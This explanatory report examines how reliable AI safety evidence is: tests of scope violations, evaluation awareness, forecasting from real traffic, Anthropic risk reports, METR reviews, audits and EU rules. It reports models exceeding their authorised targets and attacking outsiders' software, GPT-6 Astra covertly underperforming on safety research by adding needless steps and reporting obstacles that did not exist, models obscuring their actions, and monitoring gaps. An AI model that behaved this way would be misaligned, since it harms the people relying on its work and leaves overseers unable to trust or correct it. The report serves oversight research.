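Two tests of whether a model stays within its instructions ranked the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an attack on outsiders' software in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra attacked much less often when AISI told it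 that anything not listed was out of scope. The two tests may differ because of details like this in the instructions, because the models were aware of being tested, or both. Either way, OpenAI's 0% was not good evidence that Astra would respect limits in other situations.

A developer can act more confidently on a bad test result than on a good one. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after its own tests showed that the model was less reliable at reporting what it had done and sometimes exceeded its permitted scope.

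### What a passed test is worth

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test catches a fault that is there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of new models have a hidden fault, such as a tendency to attack outsiders, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If d is the share of faulty models that the test catches, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is faulty even though it passed:

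P(fault | pass) = 0.05(1 − d) / [0.05(1 − d) + 0.95]

If 50 of 1,000 models are faulty, a test that catches 90% of faulty models finds 45, so five of the 955 that pass are faulty, or about 0.5%. A test that catches 30% finds 15, so 35 of the 985 that pass are faulty, or about 3.6%, which is not much below the 5% rate before testing.

| Chance of a fault before the test | After passing a test that catches 90% | After passing a test that catches 30% |
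|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 41.2% |

Evaluation awareness can make a strong test weak. Suppose a test would catch 90% of faulty models if none of them recognised it, but two-thirds do recognise it and behave well as a result. The detection rate falls to 30%. A clean result would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it that the test was missing most faulty models.

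Running more tests helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being faulty before testing, and each test detects a fault 30% of the time. Passing one test lowers the chance to about 3.6%, and passing three independent tests lowers it to about 1.8%. If the same cue lets the model recognise all three as tests, the chance may stay at 3.6%.

False alarms matter more when a model fails a test. If 10% of sound models also failed the weaker test, the 1,000 models would produce 15 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A failure would then raise the chance of a fault from 5% to only about 14%, which is a good reason to investigate but not proof of a fault. A transcript of an attack is much stronger evidence than a failing score, because testers can read what the model did.

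Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting faults, as they can with searches of logs. They would train flawed models and give them to assessors who don't know what is wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* describes a related experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that testers can sometimes uncover a hidden difference, but one deliberately flawed model isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

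By the same reasoning as the rule of three, assessors would have to find the planted fault in 29 out of 29 flawed models to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such faults (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). Even then, a fault that arises by accident in training may be harder to recognise than a planted one.

Without an estimate of the detection rate, readers can't easily judge how much weight a developer's overall judgement deserves. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model's ability to deceive was great enough to invalidate the company's evidence. It also disclosed that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic's judgement may well be right, but it amounts to a claim that the detection rate remained high enough, and readers can't put a probability on that claim without an estimate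 of the rate.

### Measured capability depends on willingness

A model's propensities can also affect its results on tests of skill. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

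According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names in the code, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both.

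Astra's refusals of safety tasks explain little of the gap. When OpenAI excluded explicit refusals, the gap shrank only from 6 percentage points to 5. It was still 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed runs in which the model's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap almost disappeared, at 0.75 points, only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Those runs may have differed in other ways too, so this links the doubts to the poorer work but doesn't prove that they caused it. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which also fits the idea that doubts led to poorer work.

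OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research tasks was strategic. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests a simpler explanation, that the model treats such tasks as questionable but avoids refusing them openly. Safety research often involves staging attacks or bad behaviour, so a model trained to avoid harm may well hesitate to do it. If the model had refused openly, the researchers would at least have known not to rely on the result.

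An evaluator who used only the safety version would have underestimated Astra's coding ability by more than a third. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A later version of a model can therefore score lower than an earlier one even if it is just as able.

This is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because their tasks are likely to raise the same doubts. A low score may mean that the model can't do the work or that it didn't fully try, and discarding the refusals would not show which. Pairing each sensitive task with a technically identical harmless one, as OpenAI did, is a good check, but it can't show how well the model would do if it tried fully on both.

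In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests. These figures probably understate the problem, because most of the gap in the experiment involved no such explicit decision.

### Checking predictions against real traffic

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict behaviour is to publish a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues did something close to this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an older model, from users who had agreed to this use. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about the use of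 tools. The rates it found were the forecast. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

For GPT-5.4, the team froze its predictions before looking at the outcomes, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Across the three models, predicted and actual rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

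The simulation also correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by at least half. OpenAI's standard tests cover only forbidden content and use difficult prompts that had tripped up earlier models. On the cases that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the standard tests 54%, barely better than chance. That comparison involved nine kinds of content and three releases, so it covered at most 27 cases. It is still a poor result for tests that developers commonly cite in system cards, although the tests' designers mainly want to know how a model behaves under stress.

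An even simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was harder to beat. It worked about as well as the simulation overall, and the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates had hardly moved, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate for eight. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

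The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

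Awareness of being tested was much less of a problem than in traditional tests, because the prompts came from real users. On all three measures of awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. But the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour it can't detect would be missing from both. Their agreement shows that simulated conversations resemble real ones, but not that either rate is correct.

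Outsiders can't usually get a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Such predictions can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are too rough to check whether a developer has met a precise limit. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work. The short, old conversations seldom brought out these kinds of misbehaviour.

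Agents are difficult to simulate even with private data, because their actions depend on files and services that change. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

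One model can behave better than another in simulated ordinary work but worse in a test designed to tempt it. According to Financial Express, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many of the more serious signs of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's test, however, Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol. Astra may behave better on typical jobs and worse in rare situations that tempt it to exceed its instructions. A company choosing an assistant would learn more from the simulation, but even a large simulation would probably miss a rare disaster.

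## How can an outsider check a developer's safety claim?

OpenAI could compare its forecasts with real conversations because it had access to those conversations. People outside a company usually have only its public documents and whatever they can test on the finished product. To check a claim that a model is safe enough, they need an argument precise enough to challenge and someone independent who can see the evidence behind it.

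### A small safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. The developer should state in the claim what will not happen, under which conditions and for how long. The argument should include the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to support the claim, so that a critic knows where to look for mistakes.

Suppose an airline wants its AI customer-service agent to issue refunds without a person's approval, on about 2,000 requests a day. The airline claims that over the next three months, wrongful refunds will cost it less than $2,000 a day on average and never more than $60,000 in a day. The table shows the airline's evidence, with results made up for this example.

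| Evidence | Result | What it contributes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 500 past requests | 96% decided correctly | The agent understands the refund policy | The airline's own past decisions were right |
| Five runs of each request | Mixed results on 30 requests, mostly about partly used tickets | Staff keep such requests, and the claim excludes them | The software can recognise them |
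| Staged trial, in which the agent proposes and staff decide | 6 wrongful refunds proposed in 3,000 requests | An upper bound on the failure rate | Later customers behave like those in the trial |
| Payment limits outside the model | No refund above $200, and no more than $60,000 a day in total | An upper bound on the damage | The agent can't change the limits |
| Live monitoring of 100 random requests a day | None until launch | A warning if the failure rate rises | Staff recognise a wrongful refund when they see one |

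The benchmark score adds least to the argument. An error rate of 4% would mean 80 wrong decisions a day, but the score doesn't show how many would be wrongful refunds and how many wrongful refusals. It mainly shows that the model is worth testing further. The repeated runs narrow the claim, because staff will continue to handle the kind of request on which the agent was inconsistent.

The failure rate comes from the trial. With six failures, the 95% upper bound is about 11.8 failures in 3,000 requests, or 0.4%. No refund can exceed $200, so the expected loss is at most:

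2,000 × 0.004 × $200 = $1,600 a day

Monitoring shows whether this remains true after launch. Suppose the airline suspends the agent if staff find at least eight wrongful refunds in a week's sample of 700 requests. At a failure rate of 0.4%, staff would expect to find about three, and the airline would suspend the agent by mistake in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate rose to 2%, staff would expect to find 14 and would have a 97% chance of finding at least eight. But the airline could lose $56,000 by the end of that week.

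The argument's weakest assumption is that later customers will behave like those in the trial. Someone may find a message that gets the agent to pay, and post it online. The benchmark, the repeated runs and the trial would then be irrelevant, because none of them included customers with such a message. If 500 people used it on the same day, they could claim $100,000. Only the $60,000 limit would still protect the airline, and only if the agent can't change it. A reviewer should therefore try to break the agent and the payment limit before checking the arithmetic.

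The reviewer should also notice what the claim leaves out. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy it perfectly, at the customers' expense.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published arguments about catastrophic risk since October 2025, and METR has reviewed several of them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's deployed models might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer doesn't want. They judged the risk that such models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. METR (2025) had an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the internal review, and it also asked the company questions and interviewed key employees.

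Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each version, which helps readers see what changed. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from that February, which covered the risk that a model could take over research and development in some field, with catastrophic results. Anthropic called this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and its weaker models, and its evidence included a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers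 to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that a model could contribute to the risk by speeding up research long before it could automate research fully.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it. A developer's conclusion can be right even if its published argument fails, and a headline saying that METR "agreed" would leave out most of what METR found.

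In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage led with Anthropic raising its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, but considers another disclosure more serious. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026.

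The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't do much harm without people noticing. Three claims are about misalignment itself. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known faults is low, that a severe unknown fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from severe unknown faults limited to some situations is also low.

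The next two claims are about safeguards, such as monitoring. Anthropic thinks these safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known faults or from faults limited to some situations, but only somewhat likely to prevent one from an unknown fault that affects everything the model does. The remaining claims are that the company has considered the right threats and that there is little risk from someone deliberately building a fault into a model.

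Anthropic considers a fault affecting all behaviour very unlikely because of its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. It rates such a fault as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the strength of any one of these reasons. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if testers would have found faults in those models. Models that behave well whenever they recognise a test could undermine both that experience and the newest results. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations and accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

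### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In October 2026, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

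They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is more serious than disagreement about a rating, because it means Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

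The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. In response to the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method, but it did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was unflattering. Even so, a right of veto limits how much readers can infer from a series of reviews, because they see only the ones the company allowed.

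A simple calculation shows what happens when safety depends on a model's weakness. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model with a severe hidden fault, the ability to do great harm unnoticed, and safeguards that fail to stop it. With invented probabilities of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Now suppose the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do such harm. The risk becomes:

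0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 1 in 40

The risk is 50 times as high, although the model is no more likely to be faulty and the safeguards are no worse. In the first calculation, nearly all the protection comes from the model's weakness, which developers are working hard to remove.

A model's weakness is a legitimate reason to be confident that it is safe. Weakness is easier to test than intentions, because testers can give the model a hard task and see whether it succeeds. But a model that is good at acting covertly might hide how capable it is, so failures are reassuring only if testers have good evidence that the model was trying.

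Such reassurance can also go out of date quickly. METR's review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to. By then, according to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had already finished training a successor, Model 3. The review's main reason for agreement therefore no longer covered the company's most capable model, although this did not make the review wrong.

### What a full audit would involve

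METR's reviews are voluntary, and Anthropic negotiated their terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a more regular system of audits, which it defines as rigorous third-party checks with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second task matters because a company that claims very little can easily meet its own claims.

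Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a company from one component. For example, a model might pass every test while the company's security is too weak to prevent someone from stealing it. The audits they propose would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, the hardware it runs them on and how it makes decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

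Not every audit can support the same conclusions, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How serious the risks are across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
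| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions and wider checks of systems and processes | More about the whole company, but not that it has hidden nothing important | No |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | No |

The levels differ largely in how much the auditor has to trust the company. For example, a company might claim that a classifier checks every chat for help with biological weapons. An auditor who relies on the company's description might test the classifier and report that it works. With access to the logs, the auditor could check whether it ran on every chat, and might find that it didn't run on contractors' chats. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the logs were complete and that nobody had altered them. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technical research and pilot projects first.

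The proposed access includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly, but the auditors would then need evidence that the summary was accurate.

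Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds, because changes to models, software or users' behaviour can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Things that change slowly, such as safety culture, would get a thorough periodic review, with an extra one after a new release or serious accident. Software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour for changes. A finding about the airline's refund agent would lapse if the model changed or the payment limit rose, and someone would then have to check the new arrangement.

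Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might get more business if audits became standard, including Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. Others work at METR. The contributors' experience is useful for designing audits, but the possible conflict of interest is a reason to also seek views from people who would gain nothing from audits.

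### How far practice has come

METR tried a wider form of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it.

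METR's pilot improved on earlier reviews because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and they could leave without public notice until they approved the use of that information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. METR admits that the pilot did not provide robust accountability, and that some details supporting its main claims were removed without a specific note in the text.

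In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

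Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Readers of an outside evaluation of an Anthropic model therefore need to know which terms applied, since an unfavourable result might be published under one arrangement but not another.

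The October review probably gives less confidence than a good AAL-1 audit, because it relied on a single document from the company. The embedded team could get much closer to AAL-2, since its members can look for evidence that nobody selected for them. Whether they reach it depends on what they examine, and access to internal tools won't be enough if nobody has time to check the company's security and decision-making as well.

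### What METR could not publish

METR's next reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, came from a separate project that had started before the new arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

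Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can compare the estimated doubling with Anthropic's benchmark scores. They have much less evidence for checking the 80% figure, which depends on what caused the speed-up. Infobae reports that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

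On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had written about automated research in August. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Only a reviewer who had seen the private version and other internal data could have discovered this.

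A disagreement a few days later shows why thresholds need exact definitions. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not say this confidently after METR's findings. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, while METR's estimate concerned Model 4, which is somewhat stronger, so the estimate doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's decision. But Mowshowitz considers the models fairly close in capability, and outsiders can't settle the matter when most of the evidence is secret.

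### Can auditors stay independent?

METR describes how its relations with companies affected the four-company pilot. It let companies withdraw silently, partly because it needs good working relationships with them, and it challenged redactions only when it had strong reasons. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented beneath the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies do.

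METR stands by its conclusions, and its critical reviews of Anthropic are good evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it reads. But capture usually has less obvious effects than a false conclusion. An auditor who hopes to be invited back next year may ask fewer awkward questions or accept a weak excuse for a missing document, and readers would never know. Anthropic's new terms reduce this pressure because METR can publish without approval and say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

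Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Both have daily access, but bank inspectors also have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Working alongside the company's staff could also make METR's team more sympathetic to them, but evaluators who work from outside often don't know which records to ask for.

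Payment creates a similar difficulty. Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. METR avoids this by relying on donations and accepting no fee for its work. KSL reports that it does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use, and that it uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it. METR can never be completely independent in this sense, because only developers can give it access to their unreleased models.

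Donations may also be too small to pay for regular audits of every leading developer. Brundage and colleagues accept that some auditors will be commercial firms. They would require these firms to disclose financial ties and to use standard contracts so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. An independent body would oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. These measures would help, but as long as developers choose and pay their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency could still win more business. The paper therefore calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

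### Are there enough auditors?

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Six companies have promised, in a White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If each took in a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 qualified people. Finding even 36 could be hard, because the same people are attractive recruits for the developers. Each team would also have a great deal of material to review, since Anthropic's search for security incidents alone covered hundreds of millions of transcripts.

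Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, hire specialist subcontractors and automate the checks they repeat most often. Automation is probably unavoidable, but auditors should test the automated checks on planted failures, since Anthropic's automated search at first missed an incident.

Auditors are scarce, so it is also important to use them well. Anthropic's staff came across the missed incident while preparing material for METR, so the prospect of an outside check, even by a small team, can lead a company to look more carefully.

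### How much can stay secret?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR worries about.

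The safety argument for the redactions has some force, since instructions for speeding up AI research could well be dangerous. The argument is also convenient for a company that had competitors and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest explains a particular redaction. METR could help by sorting the redactions by reason, without revealing their content.

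Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive full audit reports, while the public receives a summary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this currently asks too much of auditors' judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

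Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competing developers could copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate about standards. Publication would also expose poor evaluators, because anyone could compare their evidence with their conclusions. METR tried to work this way when it investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes careful readers of that report can interpret the events about as well as its investigators.

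The two proposals suit different kinds of claim. A competent auditor can confirm in one sentence whether a classifier ran on every chat, without publishing the chats, because that is a question of fact. "The risk of catastrophe is low" is a judgement that combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence they saw for the November report. An accountant can give a short opinion on a company's books because the profession has agreed rules for what counts as a profit. Until auditors of AI developers have comparable rules, their verdicts on catastrophic risk will be only as persuasive as the evidence they can show.

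### Do audits test reliability in use?

Customers have so far learned very little about field reliability from audits of developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic cover misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio's work covers biology. An airline could not use any of them to find out how often its agent will issue a wrongful refund. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues includes unreliable performance that harms users or their property, so a future audit could cover it, but there are few auditors and catastrophic risks take priority.

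Current practice comes closest to verifying a safety claim when it checks whether safeguards work outside the laboratory. Anthropic's classifiers may have performed very well in tests, but they did not run on 133 million contractor chats and so gave those chats no protection. An auditor can find such a gap by comparing the number of chats with the number of classifier records and investigating any difference. The same method would work for other protections, such as a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

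Auditors could also examine how a developer learns about ordinary failures. They could check whether its logs record the number of opportunities for failure, what share of planted failures its searches find, and whether it warns customers before it changes a model. To compare the product with a rival's, they could use the evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose. These checks would help the airline decide how far to trust the developer's figures.

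An audit of the developer would still leave much of the airline's safety case unchecked. The airline set the payment limits and chose which requests go to staff and which sample staff inspect, and its customers will decide what to ask. The developer's auditor sees none of this. The airline needs someone independent to examine its own system, starting by trying to get a refund that the airline does not owe.

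## What evidence do laws and government policies ask for?

The main AI laws in the European Union (EU) and the United States would not require the airline to prove that its refund agent is reliable before customers use it. Laws for the most capable models mostly require developers to provide evidence about catastrophic risk. Evidence that a product works in practice is required mainly in regulated fields such as medicine, although a company that advertises an accuracy figure must be able to support it.

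### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems companies build with them. Its strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against security breaches.

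The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets unusually demanding standards for capability tests. Developers have to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and test it with the tools and scaffold that customers are expected to use. The results must also hold outside the test (external validity), but developers largely have to work out for themselves how to show this.

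Before release, the developer sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, and it must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a score reflects what the model did, although five samples would rarely reveal an uncommon fault.

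Developers must normally use independent evaluators as well, but the code exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also expect no materially different dangers and know of no other difference that would increase the risk. These extra conditions are essential because a low score can result from weak elicitation or from the model not fully attempting the task, as when GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks that looked like safety research.

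After release, developers must keep monitoring the model, for example through user feedback and reports of misuse. They must also give independent evaluators free access to it, and they can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But this monitoring is meant to find systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues list "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of such risks, but an agent that occasionally deletes one customer's database would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, so a buyer can't expect the code to produce a failure rate for ordinary work.

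Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do.

### Who checks the developers' evidence in the EU?

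These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

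The European Commission can demand much deeper access than evaluators usually get by invitation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so the developer can't watch the evaluation. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access in some respects, but none of these powers.

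The Commission can appoint outside experts to do these evaluations. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff they share with developers. Developers can object to an expert but don't choose who examines them, which removes one of the main conflicts of interest in voluntary audits.

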